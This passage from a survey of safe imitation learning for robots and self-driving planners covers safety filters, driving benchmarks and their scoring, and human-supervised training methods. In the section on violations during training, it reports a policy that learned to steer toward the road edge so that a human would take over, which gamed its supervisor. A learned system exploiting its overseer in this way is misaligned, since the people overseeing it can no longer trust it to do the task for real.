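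Cosner and colleagues tested clones that used camera images to control a simulated pendulum and a simplified car. Every run stayed safe, with h never below 0.028 for the pendulum and 0.030 for the car. These runs are weak evidence for the theorem because they lasted only one second for the pendulum and three for the car, and because the car's margins were probably much smaller than the proof requires. The researchers chose those margins because the exact constants are hard to estimate and would make the expert very cautious. They also did not train a clone of an expert without margins, so the tests do not show how much the margins contributed.

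A barrier function learned from data doesn't guarantee safety unless someone verifies it. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), a simulated quadrotor with a learned barrier function collided in 9.3% of runs in the better of two variants. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) adds learned barrier functions to adversarial methods such as GAIL. This lowered the cost rate during training, but collisions continued, and the method with the highest reward had no barrier function.

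### What a filter costs at run time

A run-time filter gives the strongest protection when its assumptions hold, and it can do so with little loss of performance. On Cao and Borrelli's track, filtering the expert removed every violation and made its laps 0.9% slower. The other tests cover cases where the model, the state estimate or the proposed actions are worse.

In the runway task, Ciftci and colleagues first gave a filter the aircraft's true position. The filter kept the aircraft on the runway but near the edge, because the cloned policy had never learned to return to the centerline. They then had the filter estimate the position from camera images. With an estimator trained on the demonstrations, the aircraft left the runway about as often as it did without a filter, and 10,000 additional training images helped only slightly. The filter intervened too late and too weakly because its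 position estimates were wrong.

On the real Crazyflie, the filter's model assumed that the quadrotor tilts the instant it receives a command, but the real quadrotor responds with a delay. In the layout with two obstacles in each row, the clone collided in 60% of flights without the filter and 40% with it. When the researchers simulated the filter's intervention without the delay, the quadrotor avoided the obstacle. SAFE-GIL had no collisions, although it used the same inaccurate model to choose its disturbances. Errors in the model make SAFE-GIL's training examples less useful, whereas the filter relies on the model for each correction in flight.

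In Qiu and colleagues' racing simulator, the plain clone with a filter collided more often than the MPC-SafeGIL policy without one. Adding the filter to MPC-SafeGIL reduced collisions further. The filter takes over when it predicts a collision within 50 steps, which can be too late if the car is heading for the curb at high speed. It does not require the predicted path to end in a safe set, so the proof for predictive filters does not apply.

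Mamedov, Reiter and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Imitation Learning of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Flexible Robots*, tested imitation learning on a simulated arm with two bending links that must reach a target without touching a wall or the ground. The model predictive control (MPC) expert was too slow for real-time use, so they trained a network with DAgger on 100 demonstrations and another 500 collected during training. Over 100 test tasks, the network ended closer to the target than policies trained by behavior cloning, GAIL and two other imitation methods. It still broke the limits, but less often than a reinforcement learner penalized for violations.

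A predictive filter reduced the network's violations to a level closer to the expert's. The filtered arm stopped farther from its target than the unfiltered one, and the filter added computing time, but the network and filter together still ran eight times as fast as the expert. When the researchers made the simulated links 10% less stiff, the network alone had more violations, while the filtered version changed little.

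Mamedov and colleagues describe the safety constraints as guaranteed, but their design does not fully support this claim. The filter models each flexible link with one bending segment, whereas the simulator uses ten, and it estimates the arm's state from noisy measurements. It also allows small violations, with a large penalty, so that the search always returns an answer. Some violations remained when they applied the same filter to the reinforcement learner.

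A filter may also override a policy for reasons unrelated to safety. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* tests networks that propose whole plans and were trained without an expert. The networks broke the limits in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes without a filter, and never with one in tests where the model was correct. The filter also requires each plan to lower the predicted cost by enough to prove that the machine will reach its goal. If it rejects a plan, it continues with the rest of an earlier one. With a strict cost test, it used the network's plans only 35.7% of the time on a vehicle and 4.4% on an arm. A looser cost test that kept the safety check and the proof of progress raised these shares to 98.3% and 97.1%, so most of the rejected plans had failed the strict cost test and not the safety check.

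## Driving in simulated and replayed traffic

The racing cars and small drones in the previous section had to avoid track edges and fixed obstacles. A car on a public road also has to avoid other drivers, whose next moves no model predicts exactly. Trying a new policy in real traffic is dangerous, so researchers first test it on recordings of human driving or in simulated traffic. These policies are usually *planners*, which output a path for the next few seconds that a separate controller then follows.

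### Predicting the human's path and driving the car

Researchers can test a planner on a recorded drive in two ways. In an *open-loop* test, the planner receives a recorded scene and proposes a path, which is usually scored by its distance from the path the human drove. The next scene comes from the recording, whatever the planner proposed. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulated car follows the proposed path, so every error changes the next scene.

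*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared open-loop and closed-loop testing on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner predicts the human driver's position and heading over 8 seconds. The closed-loop score covers 15 seconds of driving and combines progress and comfort with penalties for crashing or leaving the road. Both scores run from 0 to 100. In closed-loop tests, the surrounding traffic is either replayed, repeating its recorded movements, or reactive, responding to the test car.

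| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Imitation | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Imitation | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, with a learned long-range forecast | 84 | 93 | 92 |
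| The human's recorded path | – | 100 | 94 | 80 |

Apart from PDM-Hybrid, the planners rank in almost opposite order on the two kinds of test. PDM-Open, the best predictor, is a small network that receives only the car's own motion and the center of its lane, with no information about other cars. This hardly affects its predictions on recordings, because the human's speed and position already reflect the surrounding traffic. In a closed-loop test, its small errors add up, and the car can leave the road. IDM, by contrast, may choose a different lane from the human, which is a large prediction error but does no harm.

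A planner's open-loop score may have little to do with how it drives. Dauner and colleagues built PDM-Hybrid by adding a network to PDM-Closed that adjusts only the part of each planned path beyond the first 2 seconds. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, but the car drove exactly as before because the simulator's controller uses only those first 2 seconds.

Newer planners also show that staying closer to the human's path does not reliably mean driving better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for seven planners on a recorded dataset and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. UniAD had the smallest average distance from the human's path, 0.73 meters, but the second-lowest driving score, 37.7. The planner with the highest driving score, 65.9, had an average distance of 0.92 meters. If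 smaller distances always meant higher scores, the rank correlation between the two would be −1. The paper reports −0.36, but the seven pairs of numbers it lists give only −0.14.

### Traffic that does not react

A closed-loop test also needs a way to move the other cars, and the simplest is to replay their recorded movements. For example, a recorded car might follow 15 meters behind the test car at 15 m/s. If the planner slows to 10 m/s where the human driver did not, the gap closes at 5 m/s and the replayed car hits the test car after 3 seconds, whereas a real driver would probably have braked.

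Replay can also hide danger. If a recorded driver slowed to let the human merge, the replayed car slows even when the planner cuts in abruptly. The test therefore cannot show whether other drivers would make room for the planner or react dangerously to it. Dauner and colleagues add that objects may suddenly appear in front of a planner that drives faster than the human did.

nuPlan's reactive traffic uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the same rule as the IDM planner in the table. Each car accelerates by

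a · [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)² ],

where v is its speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap it tries to keep. The exponent δ sets how early it eases off as it nears its target speed. Once the gap shrinks to s*, the last term equals 1 and the car stops accelerating. Dauner and colleagues consider this traffic unrealistically passive, since the cars never leave the center of their lane.

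The choice of traffic affects which planner looks best. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM cars with cars whose reactions are learned from data. The rule-based planners and the hybrid planner scored lower than on the original nuPlan, and the learned planners scored higher. Some of the advantage of rules in the table above may therefore come from testing in traffic that follows similar rules.

### A safety layer on highway recordings

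Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, added a safety filter to GAIL, the imitation method that trains against a classifier. The filter forms the last layer of the policy, so the policy can train with it in place. At each step it works as follows:

1. The network draws a proposed action, consisting of a forward and a sideways acceleration, from a probability distribution.
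2. A grid divides all possible actions into boxes. For each box, the layer checks whether the car could still escape afterwards by an emergency stop or a swerve, however the other cars move within assumed limits on speed and acceleration.
3. If the proposal lies in a safe box, the car executes it. If not, the layer moves it to the corresponding point in the nearest safe box.
4. If no box is safe, the car continues the escape maneuver found at the previous step.

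The check in the second step computes

w(s, a) = min over escapes, max over traffic, max over time of d,

where d is minus the distance to the nearest car or road edge. A negative w means that at least one escape works against the worst traffic. To cover a whole box with one calculation, the first version of the method uses a limit on how fast w can change. If w is −0.5 at the center of a box and changes by at most 2 per unit of acceleration, every action within 0.25 of the center is safe too. The second version checks the corners of each box instead. That is enough under conditions which the highway task meets only roughly.

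GAIL's training requires the probability of the action the car finally executes. Because the layer moves and rescales whole boxes, Geiger and Straehle can calculate this probability by adding the contributions of all proposals that the layer maps to that action.

The experiment tested the method on highD, a dataset of car movements recorded by drones above highways. It used about 1,500 trajectories from one straight section, with 300 kept for testing. The policy controlled one car while the others replayed their recorded movements. In the table, the first number in each cell is for a simple bell-shaped distribution of proposals and the second is for a more flexible one. Distances are measured from the human driver's position over 4 seconds.

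| Method | Crashed or left the road | Average distance | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAIL | 13%; 11% | 0.47; 0.44 | 1.32; 1.22 |
| GAIL with a penalty for collisions | 22%; 11% | 0.48; 0.53 | 1.35; 1.50 |
| GAIL with the layer only at test time | 0%; 0% | 0.60; 0.59 | 1.78; 1.72 |
| Layer in training and test, center check | 0%; 0% | 0.60; 0.57 | 1.77; 1.68 |
| Layer in training and test, corner check | 0%; 0% | 0.59; 0.58 | 1.70; 1.69 |

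The layer prevented every crash, while the penalty prevented none. With the layer, the car strayed about 30% farther from the human's path on average. Some of this deviation may be harmless, such as leaving a larger gap to the car ahead, but the study did not measure progress or comfort separately.

Training with the layer brought almost no benefit over adding it afterwards, which is surprising given the paper's theory. Geiger and Straehle prove that the loss in imitation quality grows at most linearly with the length of the run if the policy trains with the layer, but can grow with the square of the length if the layer is added only at test time. In their example, a car makes a small error with probability δ at each step and would normally recover by passing briefly through an unsafe state. The layer blocks that route and sends the car to the side strip, where it stays because the policy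 never learned how to leave. With δ = 0.001 and 100 steps, the car spends about 5 steps on the strip on average, compared with 0.1 if it could return after one step. Such situations are probably rare on a straight highway.

The test also left out the main danger of braking hard to stay safe from the cars ahead, which is being hit from behind. The researchers removed other cars from the simulation once they were behind the test car, reasoning that a driver is not to blame for such a collision. Computing the set of safe actions took around 1.5 seconds on a standard processor, far too long for a car that must decide several times per second, although the researchers expect to speed this up considerably.

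### Sorting scenarios by difficulty

Most driving is uneventful, so ordinary recordings contain few situations that test safety. To find the harder situations, Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo, the self-driving company, cut over 100,000 miles of driving recorded in San Francisco into 10-second segments and used a classifier to rank them by difficulty (*Imitation Is Not Enough*, 2022). The classifier, trained on about 86,000 segments labeled by people, predicted whether one of Waymo's own planners would have a collision or near miss when it drove the segment in simulation.

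Their method, BC-SAC, trains a policy π to maximize

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] + λ E[ log π(a|s) ],

in which the second term is behavior cloning on the human's actions and λ is its weight. The reward R concerns only safety. It is zero while the car stays at least a meter from other vehicles and from the road edge, and it falls as the car comes closer. At 0.4 meters from another vehicle, for instance, the reward is −0.6. The human data teach the policy everything else about driving.

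The table shows how often each policy crashed or left the road after training on the hardest 10% of segments. MGAIL is a version of GAIL that also trains in closed loop, and SAC learns from the reward alone. Progress is the policy's distance as a share of the human driver's. The other cars followed their recorded paths. Each figure is a mean over three seeds.

| Policy | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, hardest 50% | Failures, all driving | Progress, all driving |
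|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

Across all driving, MGAIL, which only imitates, failed less often than BC-SAC, which combines imitation with reinforcement learning. On the hardest 1% of driving, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL. Reporting only the overall average would therefore make MGAIL look better, even though it does worse in dangerous situations.

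This is because the hardest 1% of segments have little effect on the average. MGAIL's 4.21% failure rate there contributes only about 0.04 percentage points to its overall rate of 2.45%. Preventing all of those failures would change the overall rate by much less than the 0.35 points it varied between seeds. There are also few failures to compare. Among 10,000 ordinary test segments, about 100 belong to the hardest 1%, and MGAIL would fail in about four of them. In the separate test set of 1,200 hard segments, it would fail in about 50.

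BC-SAC's lead on hard segments partly reflects slower driving, since it covered 88% of the human's distance. The slower pace also causes collisions with replayed cars, which cannot react. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each method from the harder segments. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of MGAIL's, a replayed car hit the test car because the test car was no longer where the human had been. Excluding these collisions would increase BC-SAC's lead, but some may be real faults. A driver who slows down for no reason in an intersection can cause a rear-end collision, and replay cannot show how often the driver behind would have reacted in time.

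Choosing harder training data helped about as much as adding the reward. On the hardest 1% of segments, behavior cloning failed 9.74% of the time when trained on all segments and 5.79% when trained on the hardest 10%. Training on only the hardest 1% raised the failure rate to 7.66%, because imitation needs a lot of data.

### How the scores weigh a crash against progress

Most current benchmarks report a single score in which safety rules act as gates. A serious violation multiplies the score for the whole scenario by zero, and an average of other qualities determines the rest. On NAVSIM, which uses recorded scenes and 4-second plans, the score is

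PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12.

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. TTC rewards keeping enough time to avoid a collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress. All five lie between 0 and 1, and researchers multiply the result by 100.

By this formula, a car that stands still without endangering anyone scores 7/12, or 58 out of 100. A crash loses 100 points and standing still loses 42, so one crash lowers the average as much as standing still in 2.4 scenes. A planner that crashes in one scene out of five and is otherwise perfect averages 80, about the same as one that never crashes but makes half the progress (79), though few people would call them equally good drivers.

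nuPlan works in a similar way, as *Mosaic* (2026) describes, but failing to make progress is also a gate there. Standing still can thus cost as much as crashing, and the score gives a planner no reason to stop when it is unsure. The average also conceals how often a planner crashes. A nuPlan score of 90 could mean a crash in every tenth scenario and perfect driving otherwise, or no crashes and somewhat slow or uncomfortable driving throughout.

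Bench2Drive uses CARLA's driving score without the penalty for slow driving and reports speed relative to nearby traffic separately, according to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). One planner in Wang and colleagues' collection scored 65.9 with the slow-driving penalty and 73.9 under Bench2Drive's rules, which also allow more time. Bench2Drive's success rate is stricter because it counts only routes completed in time without any violation.

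### Imitation and rules on nuPlan

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) compiles closed-loop results for several kinds of planner. The standard test, Val14, has 1,118 scenarios, and Test14-hard has 272 (*CoPlanner*, 2025). All planners receive the exact positions of other road users and a detailed map. Each cell gives the score with replayed traffic, then with reactive traffic.

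| Planner | Type | Val14 | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9; 82.8 | 76.0; 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Imitation and rules | 94.3; 92.9 | 78.9; 82.0 |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 92.9; 89.7 | 80.1; 76.9 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3; 90.6 | – |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8; 92.1 | 65.1; 75.2 |
| Look's lattice planner | Rules | 90.0; 90.4 | 75.3; 79.3 |

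The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same learned planner. Rule-based refinement of its paths raised the score in all four tests, by about 10 to 13 points in reactive traffic and 3 to 4 in replayed traffic. The published figures are composite scores, so they do not show how much of the gain came from fewer collisions.

PDM-Closed does well on Val14 because it simulates 15 candidate paths and picks the best with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's own. This advantage has little to do with safety. Test14-hard is biased against PDM-Closed, because its designers chose scenarios that PDM-Closed handles badly. Look's planner, which is also entirely rule-based, scored higher there by sampling smooth paths along the route and picking the best-rated one without a collision. Sorting scenarios by difficulty always raises the question of which planner they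 are difficult for, and Waymo's ranking also depended on a single planner.

### What happens when the car starts off the human's path

NAVSIM lets researchers test planners that work from camera images, which nuPlan's simulator does not supply. In NAVSIM's first version, the planner plans once from a recorded scene and cannot correct itself. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of driving policies trained further after imitation, therefore classes it as an open-loop test with better measures. The top scores are also now close together. *DriveZero* (2026) reports 95.8 for a planner trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers and 89.1 for PDM-Closed.

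The NAVSIM score is still far more informative than the distance from the human's path. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores. But this pattern has large exceptions. In the survey's list, EvaDrive has the highest NAVSIM score, 94.9, and succeeds on 40% of Bench2Drive routes, while AutoVLA scores 89.1 and succeeds on 58%.

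SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight planners and ranked third on NAVSIM, but only fifth on Bench2Drive, the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to excessive caution, which brings penalties for slow driving, but their data do not support this explanation. The Bench2Drive scores they compared leave out those penalties, and SafeDrive scored higher for progress on NAVSIM (84.3) than two planners (81.8 and 82.3) that ranked below it on NAVSIM but above it on Bench2Drive.

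The second version of NAVSIM tests recovery from errors. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, reconstructed recorded scenes in three dimensions and rendered camera images from positions around the point the human reached after 4 seconds, up to 2 meters to either side. The planner first plans from the real images and then again from each rendered view. The final score is

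s₁ × Σᵢ wᵢ s₂ᵢ,

where s₁ is the score of the first plan, s₂ᵢ is the score from view i, and the weight wᵢ is largest for views close to where the first plan ended. Over 83 planners, the correlation with nuPlan's closed-loop score was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single plan. A violation does not count if the human driver committed it too. This avoids penalizing a necessary swerve around a parked truck, but it can also excuse a real mistake.

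On NAVSIM's hard scenes, the collision score of Latent TransFuser, an established imitation planner, fell from 96.2 on the recorded views to 77.7 on the displaced views of the second step. Poor image quality is not the main reason, because the planner's total score hardly changed when Cao and colleagues rendered the original views (62.3 with real images and 61.0 with rendered ones) but dropped to 44.2 from the displaced positions. These results directly measure, in traffic, the weakness of cloning that the first section described.

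On the leaderboard for these hard scenes in March 2026, Latent TransFuser had a combined score of 25.1, compared with 54.5 for the best camera-based planner and 56.6 for PDM-Closed. PDM-Closed had the exact positions of all objects, so its lead over Latent TransFuser, the imitation planner, reflects both better planning and better information. DriveZero's camera-based planner, which learns from the reinforcement-trained planner, later reached 57.1.

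### Short routes and long ones

In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured what reinforcement learning adds to an imitation policy in CARLA. They trained a model to copy expert paths from camera images, then froze most of it and trained a small network to correct the paths, using 100 million steps of reinforcement learning. The reward multiplies route progress by penalties for minor faults. A collision or a red-light violation brings a further penalty and ends the run.

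On Bench2Drive, the gain from corrections was negligible. SimLingo, an imitation model of the same design as the corrected one, succeeded on 67.3% of routes, and the corrected model succeeded on 68.2%. On the 36 long routes of longest6 v2, the imitation model completed none without a violation, and the corrected model completed nine (25%). The corrected model's driving score was 37.4, up from the imitation model's 13.1.

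The routes explain much of the difference. A Bench2Drive route is about 150 meters long and contains one dangerous scenario, while a longest6 route is 1 to 2 kilometers long and contains 5 to 21. A policy that handles each scenario 67% of the time would complete only 14% of routes with five scenarios, and almost none with 21. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* adds that planners often train in the same virtual towns that Bench2Drive uses for testing. A high Bench2Drive score is therefore weak evidence of how well a planner drives in unfamiliar places.

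The two policies also make different kinds of mistakes despite their nearly equal totals on Bench2Drive, so choosing between them for safety requires the separate figures for each skill. With corrections, success in giving way rose from 53% to 69% and in overtaking from 57% to 66%, but success in emergency braking fell from 88% to 83% and in obeying traffic signs from 83% to 68%.

### Changing only the planner

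Rule-based planners usually have perfect information in these tests, whereas camera-based policies have to work out where everything is. *Look* removed this difference by keeping UniAD's learned perception and replacing only its planner. It tested sixteen textbook planners this way on HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from recorded streets and inserts additional cars. Nine scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and the other seven scored lower. The best one raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100.

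The improvement was largest with stationary cars, which UniAD's planner hit in 31 of 80 scenarios and the best textbook planner hit in 13. In total, UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so better planning could have prevented the crash. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the test cannot separate errors in perception from errors in planning.

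The rules did not help against cars that steered toward the test car. UniAD did not forecast the turn, so a planner that checked its path against UniAD's forecasts found no conflict. The textbook planner drove more slowly than UniAD's planner, and other cars sometimes hit the test car at a point it had already passed when UniAD's planner was driving.

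## Training with a supervisor who can take over

Researchers can train a policy on a real machine by having a person or an expert controller watch the learner and take over when danger seems near. The results to report then include violations during training and how much work the supervisor did.

Ordinary DAgger does not suit this purpose well. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that a half-trained policy may be driving while the human supplies the correct actions. The human's steering then has no effect, or works only some of the time, and people steer badly without feedback. This arrangement endangers the car and produces worse labels. Takeover methods instead give the supervisor full control for a stretch, and differ mainly in how they decide when it begins.

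### Rules for handing over control

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced SafeDAgger, which hands over when it predicts that the policy and the expert would disagree. A second network, the safety policy, predicts whether their steering differs by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training runs as follows:

1. Clone the expert from recorded runs, and train the safety policy to recognize states where the clone's steering is too far off.
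2. Let the clone drive, and switch to the expert whenever the safety policy predicts a large difference.
3. Add only those flagged states to the data, with the expert's actions.
4. Retrain both networks and repeat.

Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a racing simulator with a rule-based expert. After three rounds, the policy drove the test tracks perfectly on its own.

Disagreement between the policy and the expert is only a rough measure of danger. A steering difference of 0.05 is harmless on an empty road but may cause a crash next to another car. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) also found that a policy controlling a simulated pendulum sometimes agreed with the expert by chance in unfamiliar and often dangerous states, so the disagreement rule let it act there.

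EnsembleDAgger therefore also measures uncertainty. It trains several networks on the same data and lets the policy act only if

‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ,

where ā and σ² are the mean and variance of the networks' actions, a* is the expert's action, and τ and χ are fixed limits. The networks tend to agree in familiar states and to differ elsewhere. On the simulated cheetah, the uncertainty limit alone trained better policies than the disagreement limit alone, for the same loss in the joint score of policy and expert. The score measured distance covered and not violations, and Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their rule treats familiar states as safe. This assumption fails where the expert often has to pass close to danger.

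ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), adds an estimate of risk:

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a),

where Q is the estimated probability that the policy will reach its goal, discounted by the number of steps this takes. The human takes over if either uncertainty or risk is too high. Control returns once the policy's action is close to the human's and the risk is low. Discounting distorts the estimate somewhat. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a state 100 steps from the goal has a risk of at least 0.63 even if success is certain.

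The user of ThriftyDAgger chooses how often the robot may ask for help, for instance in 1% of steps. The method then sets each threshold so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed it. Because the thresholds are set to fit the supervisor's time rather than the amount of danger, each measure still flags only about 1% of states even if 5% are dangerous.

### A person at the wheel

In HG-DAgger, the "human-gated" version of DAgger, the human decides when to take over. The driver takes the wheel when the car seems to be in danger and presses a button to hand control back. HG-DAgger adds only the driver's actions during these takeovers to the training data.

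Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Behavior cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from 10,000 expert actions and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In the test drives, the behavior cloning policy collided once and left the road six times. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road.

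The first two policies drove only about a kilometer each. A car that collides once per kilometer on average has a 37% chance of driving a kilometer without colliding, so the difference in collisions could easily be luck. Kelly and colleagues also warn that they had little data. The counts come from tests of the finished policies, so they do not show how many violations the takeovers prevented during training.

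Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to identify risky states. They recorded how much the networks in an ensemble disagreed each time the human stepped in, and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, the policy had 7.5 collisions per kilometer when it started in states above the threshold, compared with 0.6 when it started below. This measure of uncertainty can therefore give some warning of danger, although they note that the method is unsuitable wherever a human cannot recognize danger and react quickly.

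### Violations during training and afterwards

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) counts violations during both training and testing. It introduces HACO, which learns to prefer the human's actions to the ones the human overrode, and to avoid triggering takeovers. The task was to drive to a destination in the MetaDrive simulator, on roads with traffic and obstacles. Each collision counted as one violation. In the tests, the learned policies drove without a human supervisor. Intervention weighted regression (IWR) is a form of cloning that gives extra weight to the human's corrections.

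| Method | Violations in all of training | Violations per test episode | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | – | 1.00 | 1% |
| GAIL | 3,700 | 4.42 | 13% |
| HG-DAgger | 38 | 2.38 | 4% |
| IWR | 77 | 3.39 | 64% |
| HACO | 30 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SAC with a collision penalty | 2,768 | 0.73 | 82% |
| Human driver | – | 0.16 | 98% |

Few violations in training did not guarantee a safe policy. HG-DAgger had 38 violations in training, but its policy had more than two per test episode and seldom reached the destination. Behavior cloning had fewer violations per test episode than HG-DAgger, but it covered little of the route and so met fewer hazards.

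HACO had 92 times fewer training violations than SAC, mostly because it trained for 30,000 steps instead of a million. Per 1,000 steps, HACO had 1.0 violations and SAC had 2.8. Even with a human ready to take over, HACO had 30 violations in about 50 minutes, or one every 100 seconds, which would be far too many on a real road.

A policy can also learn to exploit its supervisor. When the researchers removed the penalty for triggering takeovers, the policy learned to drive toward the edge of the road, because the human would then take over and supply good actions. When tested without the human, it never reached the destination. With a fixed penalty for every takeover, the car did not move at all, so its success rate was also zero.

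The evidence for the ranking is weak. One person took part in each experiment, and the researchers ran HG-DAgger and IWR only once. They ran HACO three times, with a standard deviation of 11 training violations, so its lead of eight over HG-DAgger could easily be due to chance.

### What the supervisor has to do

Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

B = C × (L + I),

where C is the number of takeovers per episode, L is the time lost in switching, and I is the number of actions per takeover. They compared methods on a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. Failure here means an unfinished task and not harm. Behavior cloning received extra demonstrations to match the help that the other methods got. LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger that returns control later, to avoid frequent switching.

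| Method | Takeovers per training episode | Human actions per training episode | Success alone | Success with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | – | – | 24 of 100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 20 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 44 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger trained the best policy but used more than twice as many human actions as any other method. By the formula, it was less of a burden than SafeDAgger only if each switch added at least eight steps to the human's burden. The threshold for HG-DAgger was about 38 steps. However, the formula leaves out the time spent watching, and HG-DAgger's supervisor has to watch constantly.

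In one study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots at once. The robots finished an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, even though participants watched the robots the whole time with HG-DAgger but played a memory game between ThriftyDAgger's requests for help.

### The policy without its supervisor

The methods rank differently in the last two columns of the table. LazyDAgger's policy succeeded twice as often as SafeDAgger's when each acted alone, but less often with a supervisor. On its own, SafeDAgger's policy was no better than the clone, but the supervisor raised its success rate from 24% to 85%.

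Zhang and Cho's results show the same effect in driving. Their purely cloned policy drove badly alone but perfectly when the safety policy could hand control to the expert. The expert drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. If they had reported only the supervised result, the clone would have looked as good as the finished SafeDAgger policy.

The number of violations with a supervisor is roughly the number of dangerous situations times the share in which the supervisor fails to prevent a violation. If a policy causes two dangerous situations per episode and the supervisor misses 5% of them, there are 0.1 violations per episode. A policy that causes only 0.2 dangerous situations per episode has the same violation rate if the supervisor misses half of them. As with a safety filter, only a test without the supervisor distinguishes the two policies, and such a test may be too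 dangerous on a real machine.

### Simulated experts and real people

Recent work has looked for better ways to decide when the robot needs help. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) give an example in which a car ahead suddenly turns and a human would have intervened, but the uncertainty rule did not trigger a request for help. Their method, AIM, learns from earlier takeovers to score how likely an expert is to override an action, and requests help when the policy's action scores high.

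In MetaDrive, AIM's policy succeeded in 82% of test episodes, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger, 60% for EnsembleDAgger, 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 33% for behavior cloning. Each method was limited to 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. HG-DAgger's expert has to watch every step, so HG-DAgger trained for only 2,000 steps, with 900 expert actions, while AIM trained for 7,700 steps, with 1,900 expert actions. The comparison is fair if watching is as burdensome for the expert as driving, but it does not show that AIM learns more from each correction than HG-DAgger.

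*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) computes a region around the expert's usual path before training and hands control to the expert when the learner strays too far from the region's center. It switched control less often than LazyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger on four simulated tasks. If the region is too narrow, the learner hardly ever acts and the method becomes behavior cloning. If it is too wide, training ends before the policy is good.

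In both of these studies, the expert was a neural network. It does not get tired or react late, and is probably easier to copy. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), also by Cai, Peng and Zhou, repeats the MetaDrive task with real people. A policy cloned from 20,000 steps of human driving never reached the destination, while one cloned from 2,000 steps of the neural expert's driving had reached it 33% of the time. The human was the better driver, with a success rate of 95% compared with the neural expert's 84%. EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger also did worse with human supervisors, with success rates of 36% and 45%, although they received more expert actions than they had with the neural expert.

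That study's new method, PPL, shows the supervisor where the car will be over the next second if it keeps its current action. It also applies each correction to the next few predicted states. It reached 76% with 2,900 actions from real people and 81% with 1,800 from a neural expert. HACO reached only 11% in that study but 83% in its own, where it had three times as many training steps. A baseline's score can therefore depend more on the training budget and the supervisor than on the method.

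### Making corrections easier to learn from

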